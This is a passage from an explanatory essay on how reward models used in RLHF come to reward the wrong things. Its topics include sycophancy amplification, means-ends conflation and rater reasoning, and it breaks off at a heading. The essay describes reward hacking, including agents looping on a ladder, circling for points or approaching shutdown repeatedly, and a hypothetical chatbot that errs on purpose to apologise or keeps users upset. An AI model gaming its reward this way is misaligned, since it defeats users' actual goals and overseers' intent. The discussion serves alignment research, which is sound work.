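Kobalczyk and van der Schaar measured a similar effect in reward models. They took replies already scored for truthfulness and for following instructions, and used a fixed formula to decide which reply won, so no rater's motives or mistakes could affect the verdicts. They then varied how strongly the two qualities were correlated in the training data. On new replies of the same kind, accuracy fell only from 69.3% with no correlation to 67.6% with a correlation of 0.9. On replies where one quality tended to be high when the other was low, it fell from 64.5% to 57.8% (chance is 50%). The correlation in the full dataset was 0.63, so a substantial correlation isn't unusual. They stress that enough data would in principle solve the problem, because the training data still contained a few informative cases. But more data wouldn't help a reward model that can't detect mistakes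 at all.

### What happens when the policy trains

Needless apologies may be rare while the raters are at work, but training the policy can make them common. The policy can add an apology to any reply at almost no cost, and if the rest of its training goes well, it will also make fewer mistakes that deserve one. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use a standard formula to work out such effects. If training solved its mathematical problem perfectly, the probability of a reply y to a prompt x would be proportional to

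π_base(y | x) × e^(β r(x, y))

Here π_base is the starting policy, and β measures how strongly training favours a high score over staying close to that policy. A premium of 0.78 multiplies the odds of including an apology by e^(0.78β), whether or not there was a fault. If the starting policy apologises in 10% of no-fault cases and β is 5, the trained policy will apologise in about 84% of them. With a reward model that had learned Anna's values, it would apologise in less than 0.1%. Real training only approximates this solution, so these numbers illustrate the mechanism and are not predictions about any particular chatbot.

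Shapira and colleagues tested the direction of the effect with publicly available reward models, on questions where the user had suggested a wrong answer. They sampled several replies to each question and kept the one with the highest score. Sampling more replies made the chosen reply more likely to agree with the user's error on questions where the reward model favoured agreement, and less likely on the others. They tested existing reward models, not ones trained by an ideal judge, but the formula contains no term for who the raters were.

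Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, likewise found that optimising a wrongly learned reward moves the policy away from the cases in the training data, giving it a high learned reward but a low true reward. Casper and colleagues note that developers usually respond by collecting fresh labels after some rounds of policy training. Suppose Anna labels a fresh batch in which only 10% of conversations contain a mistake. She now chooses the apology in 31.5% of pairs, and a model that can't detect mistakes learns a premium of −0.78. It will penalise deserved apologies along with needless ones, and C will still be 0.

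### Is it the rater or the model?

A reward model can fail the crossed test because of the rater's reasons or because of how the model learned. Developers can find out which by checking the raters' labels on no-fault cases. In 100 such pairs, Anna will choose the apology about 27 times and Ben about 73 times.

| Rater | Can the model detect fault? | Rater chooses a needless apology | Premium with fault | Premium without fault | C |
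| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anna | Yes, and it learns to | 27% | +1 | −1 | 2 |
| Anna | No | 27% | +0.78 | +0.78 | 0 |
| Ben | Yes or no | 73% | +1 | +1 | 0 |

Shapira and colleagues define a more exact measure for replies that agree with a user's error. It is the average log-odds that raters prefer such a reply to one that corrects the error. Log-odds are the logarithm of the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing. The same measure for needless apologies would be −1 for Anna and +1 for Ben. Shapira and colleagues prove that if the reward model can fit the labels perfectly, its average premium has the same sign as this measure. So if the raters' measure is negative and the model's premium is positive, the model has failed to learn something in the labels.

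*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) compared people's preferences with those of reward models on features such as jargon and vagueness. Ordinary people judging the same pairs of responses slightly disfavoured the features on average (a correlation of −0.12), while a reward model favoured them (+0.36). The gap suggests a failure of learning but doesn't establish one, because these people hadn't supplied the training labels, which leaned slightly towards jargon. Developers need to check the labels the model learned from before they can be confident that it learned badly.

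Labels like Ben's don't prove that a rater shares his reasons, because she may have missed the facts. Casper and colleagues describe a robotic hand that people trained by judging two-dimensional images of it. The hand learned to move between the viewer and an object instead of reaching for it, because the raters couldn't see the difference. Similarly, a rater with Anna's values who thinks Edinburgh is the capital will approve of an apology for saying London. Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters who side with a mistaken user may be favouring the more supportive reply or may share the user's mistake. Developers can separate the two explanations by testing raters on errors that the raters easily recognise.

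### When the reasons are idle

The developer who doesn't care about reasons still has a good argument, which is that a bad reason does no harm to the scores if it produces the right verdicts in every case that matters. Suppose Carol doesn't care about apologies, but her employer pays her a bonus whenever she chooses as Anna would. The bonus is no reason to think well of an apology. But if Carol earns it every time, her labels will match Anna's, and a reward model trained on them will be just as good.

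Even Ben's labels may be good enough for a narrow purpose. Skalse and colleagues show that uncertainty about the true reward is harmless when every reward function that fits the data would lead to the same result in use. Suppose a company uses a chatbot only to write to customers whose parcels it has lost. Every apology is deserved, so the company can safely train the chatbot with a reward model based on Ben's labels. If it later uses that reward model to train a chatbot for general enquiries, the difference between Ben and Anna will matter. Skalse and colleagues warn that a reward learned in one environment is not guaranteed to work in another where very different situations can arise.

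Adding no-fault cases with correct verdicts to the training data would help with the cases the developer thinks of, provided the reward model can detect fault. But an apology can be needless in many ways. For example, the user may have made the mistake herself, or the chatbot may already have apologised twice. Ben will probably approve of the apology in all these cases because it soothes the user. The developer can predict this from Ben's reasons without collecting labels for them, but not from Ben's verdicts on lost parcels, which are the same as Anna's.

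## What goes wrong when a score pays for means as if they were ends?

Ben likes apologies because they calm users, so for him the apology is a means and a calm user is the end. A reward model trained on his labels will still give points for the apology itself. Theorists call it conflation when a reward function scores a means as if it were an end. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows that conflation can lead to the worst possible result, even though pursuing the means would seem to bring a policy closer to the end.

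In one example, Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream while an AI assistant watches. She would make the same choice whether she likes the taste of vegetables or dislikes it and only wants to be healthy. The assistant should cook vegetables more often in the first case, but look for a healthier ice cream in the second.

### Reward and value

The theory is about an agent that moves between states, where a state is the agent's situation at a given moment. The reward of a state is what the state is worth for its own sake. Its value is what the agent can expect to gain from there onwards if it acts as well as possible. *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) explains the difference using chess. A player who cares only about winning would give a reward of 1 to a won position, −1 to a lost one and 0 to all the others. Keeping her queen has no reward, but usually has a high value because it helps her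 win.

Marklund and colleagues judge a policy by its average reward per step in the long run. They write r for the true reward, r* for the highest average that any policy can achieve, and V* for the value. More exactly, V*(s) is the total amount by which the rewards will exceed or fall short of r* if the agent starts in state s and follows the best policy. A learned score r̂ conflates reward and value if, apart from its scale and a constant, it is a mixture of the two:

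c r̂(s) + k = (1 − β) r(s) + β V*(s), where c > 0 and 0 < β ≤ 1

The number β is the degree of conflation. If β is 1, the score is the value. The formula includes c and k because multiplying every score by the same positive number, or adding the same number to each, doesn't change which policy has the highest average.

### How the worst policy gets the best score

The main example has three states, which Marklund and colleagues call the common state (reward 0), the instrumental goal (reward −1) and the terminal goal (reward M, a large number). An agent that tries to leave the common state succeeds with only a small probability ε at each step, so it usually waits a long time. From the instrumental goal, it can go straight to the terminal goal or stay where it is. The terminal goal always leads back to the common state.

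We can illustrate this with a story based on another of their examples. An AI therapist treats people who wash their hands obsessively. It first asks the patient to resist the urge for a minute, and should then build up to longer periods until he is cured. We can think of the common state as waiting for a patient, the instrumental goal as the unpleasant one-minute exercise, and the terminal goal as the cure.

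Suppose M is 100 and ε is 0.01. An agent that always moves on spends an average of 100 steps waiting, one step at the instrumental goal and one at the terminal goal. It earns 99 points in 102 steps, or about 0.97 per step, the best possible average. The worst policy is to go to the instrumental goal and stay there, which earns −1 per step.

Now suppose the learned score is correct except that it credits the instrumental goal with M/20, which is 5 points instead of −1. An agent that always moves on scores 105 points in 102 steps, or about 1.03 per step, while one that stays at the instrumental goal scores 5 per step. Training will favour staying, so the true average will be −1 per step. The therapist will repeat the one-minute exercise forever and never cure anyone, because a cure, though it still scores twenty times as much as the exercise, is followed by a long wait.

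| State | True reward | Wrong score | Value above that of the common state |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Common state | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Instrumental goal | −1 | 5 | 97.1 |
| Terminal goal | 100 | 100 | 99.0 |

A small error does so much damage because the instrumental goal is one step from the terminal goal and so has almost as much value, as the last column shows. The wrong score in the table corresponds to a β of only about 0.06, and with these numbers any β above about 0.02 makes staying the highest-scoring policy.

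The result depends on how long the agent has to wait. Crediting the instrumental goal with M/20 makes staying optimal only if ε is below 1/19. If ε were 1/15, an agent that always moved on would score about 0.062M per step, which is more than M/20, so the same error would do no harm. Marklund and colleagues prove that for any minimum degree of conflation, however slight, staying becomes optimal once M is large enough and ε small enough. Their proof requires ε to be below β/3 and M to be above 9/β². These requirements are stricter than necessary, since a β of 0.06 would require an M above 2,500, but an M of 100 was enough in the example above.

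Marklund and colleagues prove this only for the three-state example. They expect similar trouble wherever the agent can't often visit the states with high reward but can linger in states that have high value and a reward well below average. Shutdown might be such a case. If someone wants an AI system to shut down, and the score rewards each step towards doing so, the system could score higher by repeatedly approaching shutdown than by shutting down. They also admit that real reward functions are unlikely to fit their definition of conflation exactly.

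Video games provide some evidence that the problem occurs in practice. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. Marklund and colleagues describe an agent that Ibarz and others trained on a learned reward function in 2018. The agent scored highly as it climbed the ladder, then stayed on the top rung indefinitely. Developers can make the same mistake when they write the scores by hand. In a boat-racing game, an agent that got points for hitting targets along the course kept circling to hit the same ones instead of finishing the lap. These cases show that agents can get stuck on a means, but not how often they do.

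### Why better foresight doesn't help

We might hope that better-informed raters would prevent conflation. The theory gives little reason to think so, because raters who think ahead are one of its causes. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, consider raters who watch two short clips of an agent's behaviour and choose the better one. They suggest that a rater adds up the rewards in each clip and then adds the value, as she sees it, of the state in which the clip ends:

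r(s₀, a₀) + r(s₁, a₁) + … + r(s_{T−1}, a_{T−1}) + V(s_T)

Someone comparing ten-move clips of chess games will prefer those that leave her side in a strong position, even if nobody has won yet. This seems a sensible way to judge a clip. However, the usual method of fitting a reward function assumes that she counts only the rewards within the clip, so the fitted function can match her choices only by assigning reward to strong positions.

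Marklund and colleagues work out what this does in the simplest case, where raters always compare two single steps from the same state. With unlimited data, and enough comparisons to link all the states, the fitted score equals the rater's value function plus a constant. If the rater knows the true values, β is 1. The three-state example then goes wrong for almost any M. If ε is 0.01, for instance, an M of 1.02 is enough.

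Nobody has built a rater that knows the true value of every state, but the proof shows that even such perfect foresight wouldn't prevent conflation. The score would conflate reward with the true value instead of with a mistaken estimate of it. Longer clips help a little because more of the reward falls within the clip and the fitted score becomes a mixture of reward and value, but the mixture discussed above did badly with only 2% value.

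### Judging the decision instead of the outcome

Raters may instead judge how good the agent's decisions were. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell et al., 2022) describes two clips of a fast car near a brick wall. In one, the car is heading for the wall but hasn't hit it yet. In the other, it avoids a crash but gets scraped. Only the second car has lost points so far, but most people would presumably prefer the second clip because its driver did the best he could.

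Knox and colleagues measure the quality of an action by its optimal advantage:

A*(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − V*(s)

Q*(s, a) is the total reward to expect if the agent takes action a in state s and acts perfectly afterwards, and V*(s) is the total to expect if it acts perfectly from the start. The best action therefore has an advantage of 0 and every worse action has a negative one. Despite its name, the optimal advantage measures how far an action falls short of the best one. The regret of a clip is the sum of these shortfalls, and Knox and colleagues propose that raters tend to prefer the clip with less regret:

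P(clip 1 preferred to clip 2) = σ( regret(clip 2) − regret(clip 1) )

The researchers tested this on ordinary people recruited online, whom they taught to play a simple game. A van had to cross a grid of 100 squares, earning 50 points for reaching its destination, losing 50 for hitting a sheep, and gaining or losing smaller amounts on the way. After removing people who had misunderstood the task, they had 1,812 preferences from 50 participants. They compared the two theories by the average penalty for wrong predictions, the same kind of penalty that reward models minimise in training. Guessing at random would give 0.69. The theory that people count only the rewards in the clip gave 0.62, and the regret theory gave 0.57, a clear but modest improvement. Everybody in this task knew what counted as success, and people who rate chatbots may judge differently.

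If raters do judge by regret, the fitted score is an advantage, not a reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, asked what happens if developers treat it as a reward anyway. If the score is exact, the best policy stays the same. The best action in each state scores 0 and every other action scores less, so an agent gets the highest total by taking the best action every time. In the three-state example, staying at the instrumental goal would score −1.97 per step and moving on 0.

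### When credit for progress is harmless

An older result explains why advantage is so much safer than value. In 1999 Ng, Harada and Russell showed how to give an agent extra reward for making progress without changing which policy is best. The method is potential-based shaping. The designer assigns every state a potential Φ(s), which can be any estimate of how promising the state is. When the agent takes action a and goes from state s to state s′, it receives an extra reward of

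F(s, a, s′) = γ Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. If γ is 1, the agent gains points when it reaches a more promising state and loses the same number if it goes back. The extra rewards on any route that ends where it began add up to zero, so the agent gains nothing by circling. It also gains nothing by standing still, because its potential doesn't change. For example, an agent that climbs a ladder gets credit once for the climb and no more for staying at the top.

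Marklund and colleagues recount a 1998 experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm that lacked the second half of the formula. An agent riding a simulated bicycle earned points whenever it moved closer to its goal, so it learned to ride in circles around the goal, earning points indefinitely. If it had lost as many points by riding away as it gained by approaching, circling would have earned it nothing overall.

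An inaccurate potential may slow learning, but it doesn't change which policy is best. Knox and colleagues show that if the potential is V*, the original reward plus the extra reward equals the optimal advantage. An exact advantage therefore already includes a penalty for moving back to a less promising state. A conflated score doesn't, because it rewards the agent at every step for being in a promising state, even if the agent arrived there long ago.

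In practice the learned advantage is only approximate. Adding the same number to every step's score doesn't change the predicted probabilities of raters' choices between clips of equal length, so developers can't tell from the data whether the best actions score 0 or slightly more or less. In a task that can end, an agent that finds a loop with a total score above zero will score highest by repeating it forever. If every loop totals less than zero, the agent will score highest by finishing, even when it should continue.

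Knox and colleagues tested this with simulated raters in 1,080 runs on small grids. They compared agents that treated the learned advantage as a reward with agents that took the action with the highest score at each step. The two performed differently in only 75 runs, and the sign of the best loop's total score predicted which would do better in 73 of them.

### Ratings as lessons

People who train an agent by hand don't always mean their feedback as reward. According to Marklund and colleagues, Ho and others found in 2015 that people often gave feedback on how good an action was compared with the best one available, rather than on its immediate reward. A learner that took this feedback as immediate reward could end up with an incentive to remain in worthless states. Ho and others put their view in the title of a later paper, *People teach with rewards and punishments as communication, not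 reinforcements* (2019). A teacher who says "well done" to a pupil for correcting a mistake is telling him that this was the right thing to do next, not offering to praise him for as many corrected mistakes as he can produce.

These teachers may be honest, unlike the rater who picks an undeserved apology to teach modesty. Their feedback causes trouble only if the learner misreads it, which could happen even with Anna, who values an apology only when there is a real mistake. Suppose a user asks a harder question than what the capital of the UK is. Raters favour the right answer by half a point, which means they choose it about 62% of the time. If the chatbot gets it wrong, the user objects and the chatbot corrects itself. Anna then favours a correction with an apology over one without by a full point. A developer trains the chatbot on the total score for the conversation.

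| Conversation | Total if the worse reply scores 0 at each turn | Total if the better reply scores 0 at each turn |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right answer | 0.5 | 0 |
| Wrong answer, then correction with apology | 0 + 1 = 1 | −0.5 + 0 = −0.5 |
| Wrong answer, then correction without apology | 0 + 0 = 0 | −0.5 − 1 = −1.5 |

The policy does best under the middle column's scores by giving a wrong answer so that it can apologise for it, and under the last column's by getting the answer right. Both sets of scores fit the raters' choices equally well, because the gaps between replies to the same prompt are the same. Anna had good grounds for every choice, but the developer can't tell from her labels which column to use.

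### What the learner can manage

A good teacher also considers what the pupil can do. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) describes a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer, safer one. The short road is better for a perfect driver. But a rater who expects the car to drive badly after training has a reason to choose the long road, even if the clip being rated shows the car driving along the cliff without a mistake.

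Their model of raters replaces the optimal advantage with the advantage the rater believes in. Let π_b be the policy that she imagines the agent will follow, and A_b(s, a) the advantage of an action if the agent follows that policy afterwards. Then

P(clip 1 preferred to clip 2) = σ( α [ S(clip 1) − S(clip 2) ] ), where S(clip) = Σ γ^t A_b(s_t, a_t)

S is the sum of the advantages in a clip, and α measures how consistently the rater picks the clip with the higher sum. A rater who imagines a perfect agent will judge by regret, as Knox and colleagues propose.

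Dandekar and colleagues define the ideal belief as the one that leads raters to give the labels that produce the best trained policy. This isn't always the belief that the agent will act perfectly. They then calculate how much a mistaken belief can cost. Suppose the rater's estimate of what one action in one state is worth differs from the ideal estimate by δ. Writing J for the total discounted reward that a policy can expect, they prove that

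J(policy trained on her labels) ≥ J(best trainable policy) − δ / (1 − γ)

If γ is 0.9 and δ is 2, for instance, the mistake loses at most 20 points. The proof assumes that raters compare single steps and never choose at random, that the policy can learn a separate action for every state, and that training makes it follow every preference. Human raters and language models don't meet these conditions, so the bound is a guide to what matters, but it doesn't estimate the loss for any real chatbot.

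Results from simulations were more mixed. Raters with accurate beliefs about how randomly an agent moved usually produced better returns, but not always. Agents crossed a small grid that had a goal worth 200 points and two cliffs worth −200. Some agents made random moves, and the simulated raters assumed various amounts of randomness. When half of an agent's moves were random, raters who knew this produced an average return of −7.36, compared with −8.45 for raters who assumed perfect control. But when only 10% of moves were random, raters who wrongly assumed perfect control did better than accurate ones, by 3.11 to 1.47.

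Dandekar and colleagues also tested whether people's beliefs about an agent affect their ratings. They recruited 259 people online and, after excluding those who failed attention and data-quality checks, had three groups of 46. One group first watched a simulated car drive well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and the third saw no such video. Participants then compared 15 pairs of clips in which the car drove legally, faster in one clip and more cautiously in the other.

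People who had seen the crashes favoured caution more than people who had seen good driving (p = 0.015), but the effect was small (Cliff's delta = 0.31). If one person is picked at random from each of these groups, the person who saw the crashes is 31 percentage points more likely to be the more cautious of the two than the less cautious. The group that saw no video didn't differ significantly from either of the others. The analysis included only answers in which people said they were extremely confident.

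The instructions limit what we can conclude from this, because the researchers deliberately presented the ratings as a way to improve the car and not as a verdict on the clips. So ordinary people can take a learner's abilities into account when they know they are teaching it, but they may not do so when simply asked which clip is better.

An ideally informed rater who wanted to teach a clumsy car well would choose the cautious clip even when the fast clip showed better driving. If the developer wants raters to judge the driving itself, wanting to teach the car well is the wrong kind of reason for that choice.

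### From sequences to single replies

Most of these results concern agents that take many actions in sequence. Chatbots also have conversations with many turns, but their developers have often trained them one reply at a time. Knox and colleagues point out that the methods behind InstructGPT, ChatGPT and Llama 2 treat each reply as a separate task and ignore whatever follows it, which amounts to setting γ to 0. The policy writes its reply one word or word fragment at a time, but the user doesn't respond until the reply is finished, so the whole reply counts as a single action here.

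A policy trained in this way can't gain reward from a loop, because the score for one reply doesn't depend on the rewards available later. It has no incentive to make a mistake now so that it can apologise in the next turn, and nothing like the therapist's endless exercise can arise. The numbers from the three-state example therefore don't apply to it.

Knox and colleagues argue that the scores in this kind of training make more sense as advantages than as rewards. If they were rewards, developers would need to explain why they ignore the rewards of later turns. If they are advantages, each score already includes the rater's view of where the reply will lead, so picking the highest-scoring reply is correct. This argument is about which reading is more coherent, and their evidence that people judge by regret comes from the delivery van task, not from conversations.

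On this reading, much depends on whether the rater is right about what will happen next. In Marklund and Van Roy's example, a robot looks for treasure on a grid. The rater wrongly believes that a robot that leaves the grid on the left will reappear on the right, close to the treasure, so she prefers the clip in which it goes left. A learner that uses a correct model of the grid, and treats the rater as sharing it, will infer that she wants the robot to be on the left, when she actually wants it to reach the treasure.

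Training on single replies is especially vulnerable to rewarding means that don't achieve their ends. In potential-based shaping, an agent that gets credit for reaching a promising position loses it if it has to turn back, but a chatbot trained on one reply at a time keeps the credit whatever happens next. If a rater prefers an apology because she expects it to calm the user, the policy is rewarded even if the user gets angrier. An ideally informed rater would at least predict the user's reaction correctly.

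If developers train a policy on the total score for a conversation, loops become a risk again. A chatbot that earned points each time it soothed a user would be in much the same position as the therapist. It could score more by keeping the user slightly upset than by solving her problem, because she would have no reason to keep talking once it was solved.

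## What do tests of reward models show that they reward?

Researchers have to test whether a reward model rewards needless apologies, because they can't work it out from theory. Most tests so far have measured how much a trait adds to a reply's score without checking whether the trait suited the situation. Nearly all of them used reward models trained on ordinary people's choices, so they mainly reveal faults that using idealised raters is supposed to fix.

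### Average premiums

*SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2024) examined a reward model from OpenAssistant, an open-source project. The model was trained on 160,800 pairs of replies that Anthropic's crowdworkers had compared for helpfulness and harmlessness. The researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4-turbo label every reply for 19 features, such as eloquence and refusal. They then estimated by regression how many points each feature added to the score when the prompt and the other features stayed the same. They call this the feature's imprint, and they also measured it in an earlier version of the reward model that hadn't yet been trained on these pairs.

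| Feature of the reply | Imprint before training on these pairs | Imprint afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmless | −0.85 | +2.09 |
| Helpful | +0.79 | +1.08 |
| Eloquent | +1.40 | +0.81 |
| Positive in tone | +0.59 | +0.77 |
| A refusal | −0.12 | +0.61 |
| Honest | −0.26 | −0.17 |

Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a harmless reply that scores 2.09 points higher than an otherwise similar harmful one has an 89% chance of being preferred. Honesty seems to lower a reply's score slightly, but this doesn't show that the reward model favours lies. The regression holds helpfulness fixed, so if honest replies score higher because they are more helpful, it counts that gain under helpfulness. Some of the labels are also questionable. When two other language models relabelled 1% of the data, their labels largely matched GPT-4-turbo's on harmlessness, but matched poorly or not at all on eloquence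 and tone.

An imprint is an average over all the occasions on which a feature appears, so it can hide the difference that a crossed test looks for. Refusing is right when a user asks for help with a burglary and wrong when they ask for a soup recipe, and the 0.61 points could come from any mixture of the two. Anna valued an apology at +1 after a real mistake and −1 otherwise, and 90% of the conversations in her data contained a mistake. A reward model that had learned her values perfectly would show an imprint of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.80 for apologies, while the one that couldn't detect mistakes would show 0.78.

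Revel and colleagues also found that in 26% of pairs, the trained model gave the higher score to the reply that the crowdworker had rejected. They call this alignment resistance, but it may reflect the crowdworkers' mistakes rather than a failure to learn. Among pairs where GPT-4-turbo's labels favoured one reply, they agreed with the crowdworker in only 34% of those where the model disagreed with the crowdworker both before and after training, compared with 86% of those where it agreed both times. Either the crowdworkers chose badly in the disputed pairs or the two AI models share a mistake, and it would take a better-informed judge to tell which.

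### Adding a trait to an unchanged answer

A more direct method is to change one thing about a reply and score it again. *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* did this with a reward model of about seven billion parameters trained on the same Anthropic data. A sparse autoencoder is a network that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of features, each of which usually responds to a recognisable pattern, such as a web address. Researchers can delete one feature and see how the score changes.

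The statement that France's capital is Paris scored higher with "Thank you. No problem!" wrapped around it. A correct answer also scored much higher if the text added, in effect, that the user was right and the chatbot was wrong. The same happened with correct answers about the author of Huckleberry Finn, the largest mammal and the number of planets. Deleting three features connected with such admissions of error removed only part of the increase.

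This is half of a crossed test. The reward model gave points for admitting an error when there had been no error, which is bad enough by itself. Without the other half, where the error was real, we can't tell whether the reward model ignored fault altogether or would have scored a true admission even higher.

"I don't know", by contrast, scored too low. On a prompt where it was the intended answer, it scored −7.19, lower than an irrelevant remark about Paris or a "yo mama" joke. A reader of the post searched the training data and found 230 pairs in which the phrase appeared only in the rejected reply and 165 in which it appeared only in the chosen one. So the crowdworkers preferred the reply without the phrase in only 58% of these pairs, and nobody has checked how often the chatbot should have known the answer.

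The researcher considered this reward model weak and said he would be very surprised if ChatGPT's had the same flaws. His test replies were also short and artificial. A reward model that handles strange text badly may do better on the replies a chatbot would normally write.

*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) comes closer to a full crossed test. It tests stated confidence, which an answer merits if it is likely to be right. The researchers used RewardBench, a public collection of prompts, each with a better and a worse reply. They made two versions of each reply, one with a high confidence score and one with a low confidence score. The reward models consistently gave a higher reward to the high-confidence version, for both the better and the worse replies.

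Expressing confidence therefore raised the scores of even the worse replies, where modesty would usually have been more fitting. But it may have raised the scores of the better replies by more, in which case the reward models were partly sensitive to whether the confidence was justified. The test also varied general quality rather than accuracy, since the better reply in a pair isn't always the true one. These were ordinary reward models, and without checking their training labels we can't tell whether the raters liked confidence for its own sake or the models failed to learn when it was deserved.

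Tests like these depend on changing only the trait, which is hard. If a language model rewrites a reply to remove its apology, it may also tidy the grammar. *RATE* (2024) therefore rewrites the text a second time to put the trait back, then compares the two rewrites. In one of its examples, the original text, which had the trait, scored 0.149, the rewrite without it scored 0.146, and the second rewrite, with the trait restored, scored 0.166. Comparing the original with the first rewrite would put the trait's effect at 0.003 points, while comparing the two rewrites puts it at 0.019. One example is weak evidence, but it shows how rewriting can hide most of an effect.

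### Every possible one-word answer

Researchers can test a reward model without rewriting answers if the answers are short enough to try them all. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten publicly available reward models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Tokens are the words and fragments of words that language models work with, and each vocabulary contained roughly 128,000 or 256,000 of them. They also asked about the best thing ever and the worst.

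Comparing "best" with "worst" is a small crossed test, because it varies both a word's tone and whether a positive word suits the question. Positive words scored higher as answers to "best", and negative words scored higher as answers to "worst". So these reward models do respond to whether a positive word is suitable when a single word in the prompt shows it. In the London case, no word in the prompt shows whether the chatbot made a mistake, so the reward model would need some knowledge of geography to tell.

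A few answers, including "depends", scored well on both questions. Rewarding "depends" may be sensible here, because neither question has a definite answer. But a reward model that favoured hedging on every question would produce the same result, and telling the two apart would require a question that does have a definite answer.

The reward models also tended to score common words higher than rare ones, even after the researchers allowed for tone. This pattern was statistically significant in eight of the ten models for "worst", five for "greatest" and two for "best". Raters are unlikely to have thought that a word was a better answer because it was common. Christian and colleagues suspect that the pattern comes from the language models that reward models are built on, which learn to predict likely words.

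The human rankings used for comparison came from EloEverything, a website where volunteers say which of two things they rank higher. It supplied 1.8 million choices by 12,515 people, who were neither experts nor a representative sample. On average, a reward model's ranking had a correlation of 0.29 (Kendall's τ) with the volunteers' ranking, so the two put about 65% of pairs in the same order. The reward models agreed more with one another, with a correlation of 0.55, or about 78% of pairs in the same order.

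One disturbing disagreement is over "Black people", which the volunteers ranked about 203rd out of some 7,500 items and the reward models ranked 6,591st on average. Christian and colleagues suggest that names of minority groups appear disproportionately often in replies that raters rejected as unsafe. If so, the raters may have rightly rejected those replies as hateful, and the reward models may have learned to give low scores to the names of the groups being insulted. An ideal judge would have rejected the same replies, so reward models trained on her labels could learn to do the same.

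### What the base model brings

Developers normally make a reward model by taking a language model that has already learned from a vast amount of text and replacing its last part, which predicts words, with one that produces a score. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, asked how much the original model still influences the scores. They put 54 versions of the best-and-worst question to the same ten reward models, some built on Meta's Llama and others on Google's Gemma. They looked up the scores of words that psychologists associate with "agency", such as success and freedom, or with "communion", such as love and friendship.

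On positive questions, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. On negative questions, the pattern reversed. The differences were medium-sized (Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43).

The difference already existed in the language models. To measure it, the researchers compared the probability p that a Gemma model gives to a word with the probability q that a Llama model gives to it:

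score = ½ (p + q) × (log q − log p)

The first factor keeps words that neither model would use from dominating the list, and the second is positive if Llama is more likely than Gemma to use the word. Of 85,517 tokens, "Freedom" ranked first and "Love" ranked second from last, above only a formatting token. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models that the researchers tried. The split between agency and communion also appeared in versions of the models that had only been pretrained, before any training on rater judgements.

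To rule out the raters as an explanation, the researchers trained new reward models on Llama and Gemma with the same settings and preference data. The gap between the two was widest early in training and narrowed over the first few thousand steps. With about 77,000 comparisons, it then levelled off without closing. It took around 100,000 comparisons to remove most of it, and even that many didn't close the gap between either model and a third built on Alibaba's Qwen.

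This experiment isolates the effect of the base model better than any other described here, because both reward models learned from the same raters' verdicts, made for the same reasons. Any remaining difference must come from the base models. The difference is in a preference for certain words, and one-word answers are too short to reveal much about traits like candour or a tendency to apologise. Still, the result is awkward for anyone who hopes to improve reward models by finding better raters. Careful judgements are expensive, so developers will have fewer of them, and the fewer they have, the more of the base model's preferences are likely to remain.

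### Right verdicts and wrong reasons

In all these tests, researchers infer what a reward model rewards from its scores. Some newer reward models write out their reasons before giving a verdict, so researchers can also compare those reasons with human experts' reasons. Wang and colleagues, most of whom work on Alibaba's Qwen team, turned this comparison into a measure called rationale consistency. This is the measure on which o3-mini did much worse than o3, even though it picked the right reply about as often.

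They started from HelpSteer3, a collection of paired replies with experts' explanations of their choices. GPT-5 split each explanation into "atomic" reasons, each making a single point, and dropped vague or subjective remarks. The researchers kept the cases that yielded three to seven reasons. For the Tips adverts, the expert's explanation became four reasons: the losing adverts left out the product's name, used hashtags and exceeded the 100-character limit, and the winning adverts didn't mention playing in advance.

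The AI judge then lists its own reasons, usually five, in order of importance, and gives its verdict. A second language model compares each of the judge's reasons with each of the expert's and scores the match between 0 and 1. Each of the judge's reasons can count towards only one of the expert's, so a judge gains nothing by offering one sweeping reason that covers everything. If S is the highest total that any such pairing achieves in a case, and n is the number of reasons the expert gave, then

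rationale consistency = the average of S / n over all cases

In the Tips case, o3 matched three of the four points and scored 75%, while o3-mini matched none.

Wang and colleagues tested 19 language models, most or all of them released in the preceding year. GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 3 Pro scored well above Claude 3.5, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 3 Flash on rationale consistency, although all six were about equally accurate. The best consistency scores were only around 0.4. The measure seems fairly stable. Scores hardly changed when a different model did the matching (R² = 0.983), and the ranking of judges stayed much the same on 207 creative-writing cases annotated by different people (rank correlation 0.85).

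A score of 0.4 means that the judge found 40% of the expert's points, not that 60% of its own reasons are bad. It may have made other good points that the expert didn't think of. The standard is also slightly idealised. If an expert wrote that one reply was simply nicer, GPT-5 would probably have dropped the remark, even if it was what decided her choice. The remaining reasons are those of a more careful rater than the one who made the choice.

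The researchers also trained a judge only to match the experts' verdicts. Its rationale consistency fell from 0.251 to 0.211, and from 0.239 to 0.168 on creative writing. The share of its reasons that praised one reply without comparing it to the other rose from 18% to 62%. Also rewarding the judge for matching the experts' reasons reversed the decline. Wang and colleagues suggest that a judge trained on verdicts alone has little incentive to check evidence, which takes effort. They call a judge that is right for the wrong reasons "deceptively aligned", but nothing in their results suggests an intention to deceive.

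### Is the stated reason the real one?

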